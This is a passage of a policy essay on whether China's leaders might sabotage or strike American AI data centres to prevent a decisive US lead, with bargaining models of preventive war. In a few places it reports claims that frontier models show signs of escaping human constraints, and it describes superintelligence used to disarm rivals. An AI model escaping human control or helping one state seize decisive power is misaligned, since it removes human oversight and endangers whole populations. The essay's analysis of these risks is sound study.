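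A Chinese planner could find a complete military threat in Aschenbrenner's essay. It describes small drones that locate and sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces. Used against China, they would remove its main protection against attack. The essay also contains a literal threat to the regime, since it imagines drone swarms that could kill every opposing leader and official, along with their families. Aschenbrenner says superintelligence would make these attacks possible, but he does not propose them, and he admits that he does not know the Party's intentions. But he wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world, and Beijing could reasonably take that as a plan for American dominance.

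Anthropic's views matter more than Aschenbrenner's because he was writing as a private citizen, while Anthropic had just built Mythos when it published its paper in May 2026. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028, mainly through tighter controls on chips and on access to American models. It expects such a lead to deter aggression and give Washington leverage over Beijing on trade, AI governance and strategic competition.

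The paper also contains reassurances. Anthropic says it hopes for peaceful relations and supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety. It says its concern is with authoritarian governments, and that "we do not seek to undermine the interests or ingenuity of the Chinese people". The paper does not call for an end to Party rule.

Most Western readers would take this as a careful way of saying that Anthropic has no quarrel with China as a country, but an official trained in the Party's doctrine could hear a threat. The doctrine rejects any attempt to separate the Party from the people, and Anthropic's reassurance separates them by covering the people but not the Party. An American company probably couldn't fix this without endorsing one-party rule.

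Other American writing leaves even less room for reassurance. Remler, who previously worked on AI policy at the State Department, writes that the Party's need to protect its legitimacy "cannot coexist with a U.S.-led international order". A Chinese official who believed this could quote him in support.

Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, discusses the use of force directly in a report that CNAS published on 27 August 2026. The summary recommends that officials rehearse a scenario in which Washington must decide whether and how to intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI, and that they prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes more explicit passages from the body of the report on sabotaging the leading state's systems by infiltration or cyberattack,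 and the remark that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". The report's options include preventive strikes before China has AGI.

Stokes wants officials to study the options, and he considers strikes the most dangerous of them and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French site Developpez. Headlines made this sound like a demand for war. 华侨网, an overseas Chinese news site, acknowledged that CNAS is not the government but said that open discussion of such strikes poisons the atmosphere.

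Hu Xijin, the former editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, took the report more seriously. He warned readers on 4 September not to dismiss it as one man's fantasy, because people like Stokes move between think-tanks and government. He said China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate against targets in the United States. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. Hu stressed that he was speaking as a private person and that firmness would make war less likely.

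Hu's reasoning is almost entirely about power. He says Americans might attack to preserve their economic and technological dominance, and he doesn't mention a plot to overthrow the Party. He proposes retaliation and doesn't suggest that China should strike first. So even this angry response to an American threat is evidence for a military reading.

Stokes was writing about a Chinese lead, so his report is much better evidence of what some Americans might do to avoid falling behind than of how they would use a lead of their own. But the same logic applies to whichever country is behind. Wilkins takes the "laggard state" in the sabotage passage to be the United States, although for now the laggard is China.

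Essays and think-tank reports are weaker evidence of American intent than the government's actions. Kot recounts that Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said in 2023 that the export controls were not meant to stifle China's economic and technological modernisation, while outside analysts described the 2022 controls as an attempt to block China's rise. Chinese officials can cite the controls themselves as proof that Washington wants to hold China back. But they can also cite contrary evidence from May 2026, when Xi and President Donald Trump discussed AI in Beijing and, as CNAS notes, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. None of this shows an American plan to use AI against Party rule, though the doctrine would lead officials to suspect one.

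### Democracies fear foreign AI too

Fear of foreign technology is not peculiar to one-party states. In 2024 the US Congress passed a law to force the sale of the video app TikTok by its Chinese owner, partly because members thought that Beijing could use it to influence Americans. Remler sees dangers from Chinese AI in three areas:

- military power and hacking
- censorship, surveillance, espionage and influence campaigns
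- industrial dominance and foreign dependence on Chinese products

He objects in particular to Chinese models that carry the Party's ideology into software used by millions of people. He also argues that Americans should worry about what these models can do even while the models are behind American ones. Much of this could appear in an article by Chen Yixin if the countries' names were reversed.

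Democratic and authoritarian governments both worry about propaganda, spying and dependence, which weakens any claim that Beijing's fears must come from its political system. Democracies have also mistaken domestic dissent for foreign subversion, as the United States did during the anti-communist investigations of the 1950s.

The clearest difference is what the rulers can lose. If foreign propaganda changed the result of an American election, the losing party could run again four years later. Many Americans would regard the result as illegitimate, but the country would still have a procedure for replacing its government. In China the Party has no lawful way to lose power and return, so a large enough loss of public support threatens the political system and the people who run it.

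The Party also fears a wider range of information than American officials do. They mostly object to foreign lies, hidden manipulation and the collection of personal data, while the Party also objects to accurate accounts of the Tiananmen Square massacre. A foreign model could therefore endanger the Party just by answering questions accurately, even without a hostile campaign behind it. A promise from Washington to stop spreading disinformation would not remove that danger.

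A mistaken official fear may last longer in China than in a democracy, where outsiders can challenge it more easily. TikTok fought the American law to the Supreme Court and lost, but the government had to defend its reasons in public, and the judges relied on the risk to users' data instead of the argument about propaganda. Chinese scholars and companies can persuade regulators to soften a rule, as they did in 2023, but nobody can sue the Party for exaggerating a threat to its power.

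These differences give China's leaders an additional reason to fear an American lead, but they don't show that this additional fear is what would lead to an attack. The most explicit public proposal to consider bombing another country's AI data centres, by Stokes, came from a think-tank in Washington. The prospect of a rival getting ahead was reason enough for the proposal, although no ruling party there feared losing a monopoly on power.

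## Whether Beijing expects an AI lead to be decisive and lasting

How much China's leaders would risk to prevent an American AI lead depends on how large and lasting they expect it to be. A "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead so great that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep that power. Most leads fall far short of this. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from dominating eastern Europe or building its own bomb.

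Beijing would be under strong pressure to act early only if it expected the American lead in AI to be both large and lasting. China has lived with an American lead in submarines for decades because that lead never let Washington dictate to Beijing. If a lead is large but brief, China has reason to wait. For example, Chinese officials might believe that sabotage could set an American laboratory back by a year. If they expected to catch up within six months without it, they would be risking war to avoid half a year of weakness. But if they expected never to catch up, even a poor chance of success might seem worth taking, because the operation could affect who holds power for generations.

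A brief technical lead could still have permanent effects if the leader used it to disarm its rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this might happen. AI systems that do AI research could build better successors, which would build better ones in turn, until this "intelligence explosion" produced superintelligence. Its owner might then be able to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence.

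Rendall and his co-authors also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them, and that other writers expect spies to steal the technology so quickly that any advantage would be brief. But they add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to shoot in a crisis. Beijing's beliefs about a decisive advantage therefore matter even if no such advantage is possible.

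### A plan to spread AI

China's economic policy suggests that its leaders expect most of AI's benefits to come from widespread use. The AI Plus plan of August 2025 set adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 for applications such as AI agents and smart devices. If they expected the first country with superintelligence to rule the others, China's leaders would have little reason to make these targets their headline goals.

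A June 2026 essay by Yang Jianlei in *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*, defends this approach. Yang calls AI a tool of production without consciousness or judgement of its own, and warns that treating it as a kind of mind could lead to strategic mistakes. His argument implies that the American lead is real but that China can overcome it. He admits that China still depends on foreigners for the best training chips and is used to following the West's theoretical breakthroughs. To make up for this, he points to China's plentiful electricity, its complete range of industries and its many practical uses for AI. He also thinks foreign restrictions will push China to find a cheaper method than adding ever more computing power.

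Some Western researchers doubt that China is in a race to AGI at all. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that China's leaders were directing an effort to build AGI, and that the story of a race served Western companies. Kyle Chan of the RAND Corporation reached a similar conclusion in February 2026, noting that Chinese policy documents rarely mentioned AGI and that Xi did not use the term in his instructions to the Politburo in April 2025. A LessWrong introduction to the English translation of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a 2025 article by Rong and Hu in the Chinese army's newspaper, summarises the debate.

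But the race is not purely a Western invention. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing to 2017, when China published its plan to lead the world in AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector.

A government can also stay out of a race because it expects to lose. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen team, said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones. With so much less computing power, China's best strategy might be to spread cheap models through the economy, even if its leaders feared what the winner could do. AI Plus is therefore better evidence that Beijing isn't racing than that it would be calm about an American victory. Beijing has a better reason for calm in the measured gap between American and Chinese public models, which is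 only a matter of months.

### The Chinese term for AGI

The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* explains that *tongyong* suggests something in wide use and doesn't imply the sweeping ambition that the English phrase does. A Chinese official who calls for it may want a machine that matches people at most mental work, or just a model that can handle both customer service and translation.

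Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) makes the strongest case for the ambitious reading. The essay traces AGI programmes in Beijing and other provinces back to 2020 and finds AGI-linked targets in the AI Plus plan. It also argues that the Party wants both frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption because each supports the other. This is a fair reason not to treat adoption targets as proof that Beijing has no interest in the frontier. But the LessWrong introduction objects that much of the evidence consists of references to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, most of which fit the modest meaning better.

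It is similarly unclear whether the Politburo's call for "general AI" in April 2023 and the five-year plan of March 2026 refer to AGI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* pointed out that the plan gave the subject less than half a sentence in 140 pages. If the leaders did mean AGI, such a brief mention suggests they did not expect it to decide the future of the world.

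### Chinese writers who expect more

Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng avoided the ambiguity in a January 2025 article for PLA Daily by spelling out the Chinese term once and then using the English letters "AGI". Both work at the National Defence University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu designed the army's first large computer war-gaming system, and he is the specialist who had warned that a country falling behind in intelligent warfare might never catch up.

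The paper argues that today's AI may only improve existing weapons, but that AGI would change war much more because it would speed up science itself. AGI would also favour attackers, so the best defence would be to strike first, which would make war more likely. If the two sides were very unequal, the weaker might have no chance to act. The paper ends by urging readers to learn how to guard against an enemy's surprise attack with AGI.

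This comes close to describing a decisive advantage, but Rong and Hu don't recommend preventive action. They describe striking first as a danger, and they mean a clash between armed forces, not an attack on a laboratory still trying to build AGI. They expect AGI to spread more easily than nuclear weapons, which makes a lasting monopoly unlikely, and they warn that armies with no experience of AGI will tend to overestimate their opponents. Their signed article ran in a discussion column. The translator found no visible follow-up, and the army's later writing on AI turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models.

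Talk of superintelligence has spread outside the army. In January 2026 People's Daily published a conversation with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about why the world was paying attention to it. Chinese company leaders now discuss AI that improves itself. Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to Thibodeau's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). His impression is that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously but not the superintelligence that might follow. If so, they lack the main reason to think a short lead could become permanent.

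Chinese expectations about the gap also change quickly. In January 2026 executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said China had only a slim chance of catching up, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening*. By September Zhou Li wrote for a Chinese reading society that the gap was still narrowing. He cited Kimi K3, a Moonshot model that had come fourth among 189 models in an independent ranking, and new releases from DeepSeek and Zhipu. Neither assessment was neutral, since the executives needed money and chips and Zhou was celebrating a national success. But such a large change in eight months suggests Chinese views of how long the lead will last depend heavily on the latest models.

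Zhou also writes that every major country treats AI as a field in which to seize the "commanding heights" of future development. Party texts are full of phrases about seizing heights, opportunities and the initiative. This language shows that the leaders want to be ahead, but Chinese officials also use it about ordinary industries, so it is poor evidence that they expect the loser to be helpless.

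State media reject the idea of a decisive AI race. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, quote a China Daily editorial from September that criticised Americans for seeing AI as an "existential, winner-take-all contest". Beijing has an interest in saying this, because talk of such a contest helps Washington justify export controls. Scepticism about AI within China is more convincing evidence that a lead may not be seen as decisive. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, found a growing number of sceptics in China's media, universities and policy circles, some of whom thought the technology was overhyped and might not produce the growth that many expected. People who doubt that AI will transform China's economy are unlikely to expect it to give the United States global dominance.

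### Whether AI could cancel China's nuclear deterrent

Chinese military specialists have worried for longer about a narrower form of decisive advantage. "Strategic stability" is a condition in which neither of two nuclear powers thinks it would gain by striking first. It depends on each side being able to retaliate. *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, a CSET paper, examines 58 journal articles that Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics wrote between 2016 and 2020.

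These writers generally expected AI to undermine strategic stability. They most often argued that it could cause miscalculation or escalation and make retaliation harder. They particularly feared that American advances would overwhelm China's air defences, expose its command systems to attack or leave it less time to respond. The causes they named included software that finds and exploits flaws in other software, and an American anti-ship missile that uses AI.

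The Chinese writers also tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. CSET compares this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when many Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. A government that made this mistake could fear a decisive lead that didn't exist. But the writers mostly used the perceived gap in AI to argue for faster research at home, much as American politicians used the missile gap to argue for more missiles.

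The articles predate ChatGPT, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Some of the fears, such as automated hacking, look more reasonable since Claude Mythos arrived.

In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2025), Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University writes that Chinese strategists think AI could make nuclear command systems faster and more resilient, but could also flood leaders with information and give enemies new ways to deceive them. He mentions experts who think AI will favour attackers so strongly that whoever strikes first will win, and asks whether China and the United States could both accept this reasoning. Some Chinese experts answer that ordinary nuclear deterrence will keep working as long as a country can reliably retaliate. On that view, an American AI lead would become decisive only if it threatened China's ability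 to retaliate, and China could respond by protecting its nuclear forces.

Nuclear weapons would not protect the Party in the same way. The Soviet Union collapsed with its arsenal intact, so an AI lead could be decisive against the Party but not against China. For example, an American system that permanently defeated Chinese censorship might threaten Party rule without affecting China's nuclear arsenal. The Party's doctrine should make officials alert to this possibility, but the Chinese writers who discuss a decisive advantage mostly describe a military one.

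### How Beijing has reacted to being behind

The Party's past behaviour suggests how it would respond if the gap widened. Singer and Sheehan find that its AI policy since 2017 has followed a cycle in which leaders loosen controls and use technology to drive growth when they think China is technologically weak, then reassert ideological control when they feel strong.

| Period | How the leaders saw China's AI | Economy | Policy |
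|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind, but able to catch up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely level with America, ahead in facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | A crackdown on technology companies and new rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT, with chip supplies at risk | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules and more support for developers |
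| Since early 2025 | Confident again after DeepSeek's success | Weak, with funding for AI start-ups down by almost half in early 2025 | AI Plus, but also mandatory labels on AI content and closer supervision of DeepSeek |

The third period is the most useful for predicting the effect of a foreign lead. In late 2022 the Party faced ChatGPT, new American chip controls, a weak economy and street protests against its Covid-19 policy. Singer and Sheehan write that the chip controls then seemed to pose a major, perhaps existential, risk to Chinese AI. Even under that pressure, the Party softened its draft rules for chatbots and concentrated on catching up.

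The Party had reacted similarly to a much larger military gap. The Ideas Letter quotes a Chinese military expert who said that the 1991 Gulf War made the army realise it was decades behind the Americans. China's leaders responded with a long modernisation programme. They knew the gap would last, but China had nuclear weapons and American forces were not about to use their advantage against it.

Based on this cycle, Beijing would most likely respond to a widening AI gap by investing more and loosening regulation at home. This prediction is tentative because it rests on only four periods, and before 2025 the economy and the leaders' technological confidence rose and fell together, so it is hard to tell which drove policy. The cycle also describes only how the Party treats Chinese companies, not foreign laboratories. Most importantly, the leaders could still believe in each period that China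 would catch up, so there is no precedent for how they would react if they lost that belief.

### Xi and the fear of losing control

A government might also fear that nobody, including the country that built it, could control the most advanced AI. In his July 2026 speech to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, officially translated as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control". He asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and said that AI should not be a "solo performance by a single country". He also welcomed the new Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

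In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the German think-tank MERICS identifies this as Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. She cautions that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says Chinese officials treated the dangers of advanced models as remote when Chinese models lagged, and take them more seriously now that China is near the frontier. If Lu is right, a widening American lead could make Beijing less interested in safety just as American systems became more powerful.

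A November 2026 article on the website of *Qiushi* uses stronger language. It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that an intelligence explosion could give AI goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival, and that no country can manage such risks alone. The article also says that a few rich countries control most large models and AI investment, but it presents this as unfair to developing countries and doesn't suggest that the leader could dominate everyone else.

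Fear of losing control of AI could make an American lead look worse to Beijing. Chinese officials cannot inspect the unreleased models in American laboratories, and an accident there could harm China too. That would give them a reason to stop a reckless laboratory even if they did not fear American domination. If they also took "control" to mean political control, any powerful system outside the Party's reach would seem out of control to them from the start.

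The same fear makes a decisive advantage less plausible, because an AI system that nobody can control does not give its owner power over rivals. It also makes several forms of preventive action less attractive. Sabotage might persuade the Americans to rush and skip safety work, and a Chinese laboratory that overtook them would face the same danger of losing control. A Global Times report, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026), makes part of this argument, warning that no winner can escape the risks of AI.

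So far, the fear has coincided with more talk of cooperation. Thibodeau reports that the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of the meeting gave little more detail. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists similar earlier statements from China, such as Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's 2025 warning against reckless competition between countries. MIRI selected the statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are not a representative sample of Chinese opinion.

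Cooperation looks much less attractive to Beijing when it would preserve an American lead. In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development. He also wanted tighter chip controls on China, partly because he thought a larger American lead would leave more room to slow down. China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering". In the Global Times report *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts said that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China.

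Sheehan and Zhuang found that the official criticism was mostly about what Amodei said about China and hardly addressed the idea of slowing down. In private, some influential members of China's AI policy community told them they were interested in the idea. Others are firmly opposed. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). An offer that limited both countries' laboratories equally would better test whether Beijing fears losing control of AI more than falling behind.

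### Signs of a change of belief

Several developments would suggest that China's leaders had come to expect a decisive and lasting American lead, although each could have another cause.

| Observation | Why it would matter | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| A Central Committee document names superintelligence unambiguously and says that its first owner could dominate other countries | The leadership would be committing all officials to this view | A wish to justify more spending |
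| The state moves scarce chips and electricity from AI Plus projects to one or two frontier laboratories | It would be giving up growth in order to be first | Disappointing results from AI Plus |
| Chinese companies stop publishing the weights of their best models | Officials may think even small advantages are too valuable to share | A need for revenue, or fear of misuse |
| Chinese leaders say that the gap has become permanent | They would no longer expect waiting to help | An effort to rally the public |
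| The army argues for using nuclear weapons first because of AI | It would no longer trust China's ability to retaliate | American missile defences |
| Regulators tighten controls after a major American advance | The usual response to falling behind would have changed | Unrest at home |

Moving chips and electricity would be the strongest evidence of how Beijing views an AI lead, because it would be expensive and outsiders could detect some of it from data centre construction. A change in nuclear planning would matter more for the risk of war, but Beijing could keep it secret for years.

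## When fear for the regime makes preventive action rational

Chinese leaders could see an American AI lead as a danger to the Party and still not act against it, because attacking a stronger country is also dangerous for a government. Their decision would depend on whether they thought acting or waiting was more dangerous. Political scientists have built formal models of this choice, but most of the models leave out rulers' fear of losing power at home.

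### Prevention and pre-emption

Preventive action is a response to a rival's future power. Chinese agents would be acting preventively if they wrecked an American data centre because of what its models might be able to do in three years. Pre-emption means striking first because the rival is about to attack, as Chinese commanders would be doing if they fired while American bombers were heading for China's missile bases.

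A government that pre-empts gives up little by starting a fight it expects whatever it does, whereas one that acts preventively breaks a peace that might have lasted, based on a forecast. Many lawyers accept the use of force against an imminent attack, but few accept it against a distant danger. Governments therefore have a reason to blur the distinction, as the United States did when it justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq with a doctrine of pre-emption.

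In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon illustrates pre-emption with two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can trust a truce. In Fearon's model, states are in the same position, and no peace can hold, when striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war.

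Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes a war by itself, and thinks preventive motives have mattered more. He quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. AI could encourage either kind of attack. A system that could find and destroy an enemy's missiles would give both sides a reason to strike first in a crisis, and a laboratory that might build such a system in a few years would be a target for a preventive attack.

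### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

War destroys lives and property, so two governments that know how a war would probably end should both prefer to agree on a similar division without fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows this with two states that divide a territory worth 1. Suppose that state A has a 0.6 probability of winning all of it, and that a war would destroy a fifth of its value. A can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting, and B 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If B offers A 0.48 in peace, A loses nothing by accepting and B keeps 0.52. This leaves the question of why governments sometimes go to war instead of reaching such a bargain.

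One answer is that governments have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. A government may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide it to keep the advantage of surprise. This problem is severe in AI because American laboratories hold models that Beijing cannot examine. The laboratories could hardly prove how good those models are without revealing things they want to keep secret.

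More information would not always prevent war, however. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Similarly, a clear view inside American laboratories would alarm Beijing if it revealed a decisive lead, although a small lead would be reassuring.

The other answer is the commitment problem. A rising state cannot believably promise not to use its later strength, and this can cause war even when both sides know everything about each other. Suppose the United States is about to become much stronger and asks China to wait, promising to treat it fairly afterwards. Once stronger, the United States will have reason to demand more, and no higher authority can hold it to its promise. China can foresee this, so it may prefer to fight while its chances are better.

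According to Powell, large and rapid shifts in the distribution of power underlie preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over anything that makes its owner stronger in the next dispute. Advanced chips are a modern example of such an asset, since a deal that gave one country more of them could weaken the other in every later negotiation. If power shifts slowly, governments have time to adjust the terms between them, and the side losing power has less reason to fight.

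In these models, the declining state attacks. The rising state has an interest in peace because its position improves with time, although *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) cites Germany and Japan in the Second World War as rising states that fought anyway. A state is "declining" if it is losing power relative to its rival, so if American AI pulled far enough ahead, China would be the declining state even while its economy and army kept growing.

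### A simple model

The reasoning can be reduced to one decision by the declining state. Lasting control of whatever the two sides are competing for, such as political influence in East Asia, is worth 1. The other quantities are:

- p1, the state's chance of winning a war now
- p2, its chance of winning a war later, after power has shifted
- c, the cost of war, on the same scale as the stake
- d, the weight of the future, between 0 and 1

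Fighting now is worth p1 − c.

Waiting is worth (1 − d) + d(p2 − c), where the last bracket never falls below 0.

The term 1 − d is the value of controlling the whole stake until power shifts, which is the most a rival could offer to keep the peace. After the shift, the rival has to offer only what the weaker state could get by fighting, which is p2 − c. If that figure is negative, fighting would leave the weaker state worse off than getting nothing, so the rival can offer it nothing.

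Suppose that p1 is 0.5, p2 is 0.45, c is 0.2 and d is 0.9. Fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30 and waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325, so the state waits. It would fight if it expected its later chance of winning (p2) to drop below about 0.42.

A believable promise would remove that motive for war. If the rival could guarantee the weaker state 0.30 after the shift, waiting would be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37, however far p2 fell. The rival would also gain by avoiding a war, but it would later want to break the guarantee.

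The result depends on the assumption that the rival offers everything it can today. If the declining state controlled only half of the stake before the shift, waiting would be worth 0.275, and the state would fight for purely military reasons. The numbers show how the parts of the argument fit together, but they don't measure the odds of a war between China and the United States.

### Adding the rulers' survival

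So far the model treats the state as one actor with one interest, but rulers can fall while their country remains safe. Powell describes one way domestic politics can cause fighting, when power shifts between factions that cannot trust each other to share the gains. The Party, by contrast, fears for the survival of the whole ruling group.

The following extension is an illustration made for this report, not an established model, and its numbers are invented. L is the rulers' loss if they fall from power, rw is their risk of falling if they wait, and rf is their risk of falling if they fight. The extension subtracts rf·L from the value of fighting and rw·L from the value of waiting. If L is 1, the rulers consider losing power as bad as losing the entire stake.

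| Case | Fighting | Waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear for the regime | 0.30 | 0.325 | Wait |
| L = 1, rw = 0.10, rf = 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.225 | Fight |
| L = 1, rw = 0.10, rf = 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.225 | Wait |
| c = 0.8, as in a nuclear war, before any fear for the regime | −0.30 | 0.10 | Wait, unless rw·L exceeds rf·L by more than 0.40 |

Fear for the regime affects the choice between fighting and waiting only through the difference in their risks. If the rulers thought they had a 40% chance of falling either way, they might be terrified, but their fear would give them no reason to choose one over the other. A Chinese text that shows how much the Party fears American AI is therefore evidence about the risk of waiting (rw), but it doesn't show that war would be safer.

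Starting a war can itself bring down a government. With p1 at 0.5, the state loses half of the wars it starts. If one defeat in ten brought down the rulers, and victory never did, the risk of losing power by fighting (rf) would be 0.05 and they would fight. If three defeats in ten did so, rf would be 0.15 and they would wait. The Party's doctrine makes it plausible that a lost war over Taiwan would threaten the whole political system, so the doctrine raises the risk of fighting as well as the risk of waiting. Fearon similarly argues that when weapons make total victory or total defeat more likely, governments concerned mainly with survival may find war less attractive.

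Fear for the regime also changes the decision only when fighting and waiting are nearly equal on military grounds. In the first row of the table, fighting is worth only 0.025 less than waiting, so a small difference in risk can reverse the choice. If the state expected no military decline, so that p2 stayed at 0.5, waiting would be worth 0.37, or 0.07 more than fighting, and the difference of 0.05 that changed the decision before would be too small. If p2 instead fell to 0.2, waiting would be worth only 0.10 and the state would fight even without fear for the regime, so that fear could change the decision only by holding the rulers back.

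The more the rulers value power, the less closely balanced the military case has to be for their fear of losing power to decide the matter. If L were 5 instead of 1, a difference of five percentage points between the risks would count for 0.25. That would outweigh many military considerations, but it would still not justify a nuclear war in this model, because the rulers would have to believe that the war lowered their risk of falling by more than eight points. It is hard to see why they would, since a nuclear exchange would probably kill many of them and destroy the state through which they rule.

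Sabotage would cost less than a war and, if it stayed secret, endanger the rulers less. Fear for the regime could therefore push the rulers into sabotage more easily than into war, provided that sabotage could work. They would still have to consider the chance that the operation would be discovered, leading to American retaliation and then war.

An American lead in AI could also create pressure to act even if it left China's chances in war unchanged. Powell shows that a state may prefer to fight if deterring a rival forever would cost more than the expected cost of removing the threat. His argument concerns military spending, but censorship also requires continual spending. If American AI forced China to spend ever more on finding hostile posts and intruders in its networks, some officials might start to think a single attack would cost less. They would have to believe that the attack would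 end the expense, which is doubtful because Chinese models can write the same posts.

### How likely an attack over AGI is

In the RAND study *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. They examine three scenarios for preventive war and conclude that its probability is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to start a war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

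The second finding can fit with the idea that rising states stay peaceful, because a country with a monopoly on AGI would be at the height of its power and could expect to decline once others caught up. It would also have AGI to help it attack, and it would know what AGI could do, whereas a country that was behind would have to act on a prediction. The finding implies that if the United States built AGI first, it would be more likely to attack China than China would be to attack it.

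Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect more violence. They predict that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival alone were about to build superintelligence, and would attack its data centres with hackers or even missiles. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out their argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Patell and Guest place the three at the high end of the range of forecasts, and Burdette and other colleagues at the low end. Nobody has observed such a race, so both ends rest on analogy and argument.

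Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the RAND study's four main variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025). The table shows how the Party's doctrine would probably affect each variable, as inferred from Chinese texts.

| Variable in the RAND study | Likely effect of the Party's doctrine | Pressure to attack |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in the balance of power | Adds a loss of political control to the military loss | Higher, if officials expect the lead to be large and lasting |
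| How well preventive strategies would work | Doesn't change what works, though a habit of acting early may make officials too optimistic | Much the same |
| How much those strategies would cost | Makes defeat or retaliation more frightening, because it could end Party rule | Lower |
| Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable | Leads officials to expect Western attempts to end Party rule whatever China does | Higher |

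The doctrine would probably most affect whether Chinese officials see conflict as inevitable. RAND counts the expectation that a stronger rival will make excessive demands as part of this perception, and few demands would seem more excessive to the Party than competitive elections. Officials who are sure this demand will come gain little by waiting. But the Party has warned of hostile forces for decades while trading with the West and sending students there, so it can evidently believe in permanent political hostility without expecting a war.

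According to the passages Clark quotes, the danger of preventive action is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If they also thought force could stop a rival without leading to general war, "they might roll the iron dice". Slow adoption would reduce the pressure to act, since countries that were behind would have time to respond. China's leaders have mostly treated AI as a technology that spreads through the economy, which is closer to the beliefs that make preventive action less likely.

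Clark concludes from this that explaining the power of advanced AI to political leaders may help them prepare for it, but may also give them a reason to attack. American officials who describe AI as a race for world domination could give Beijing such a reason.

The RAND study also recommends making attacks less likely to succeed by spreading AI development across many data centres, protecting them better and building spares. This would reduce the benefit of an attack even if Beijing did not trust the United States. The Party would be no less afraid, and might even find a well-protected programme more threatening, but it would have less reason to act on that fear with an attack that would probably fail.

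### What nuclear weapons change

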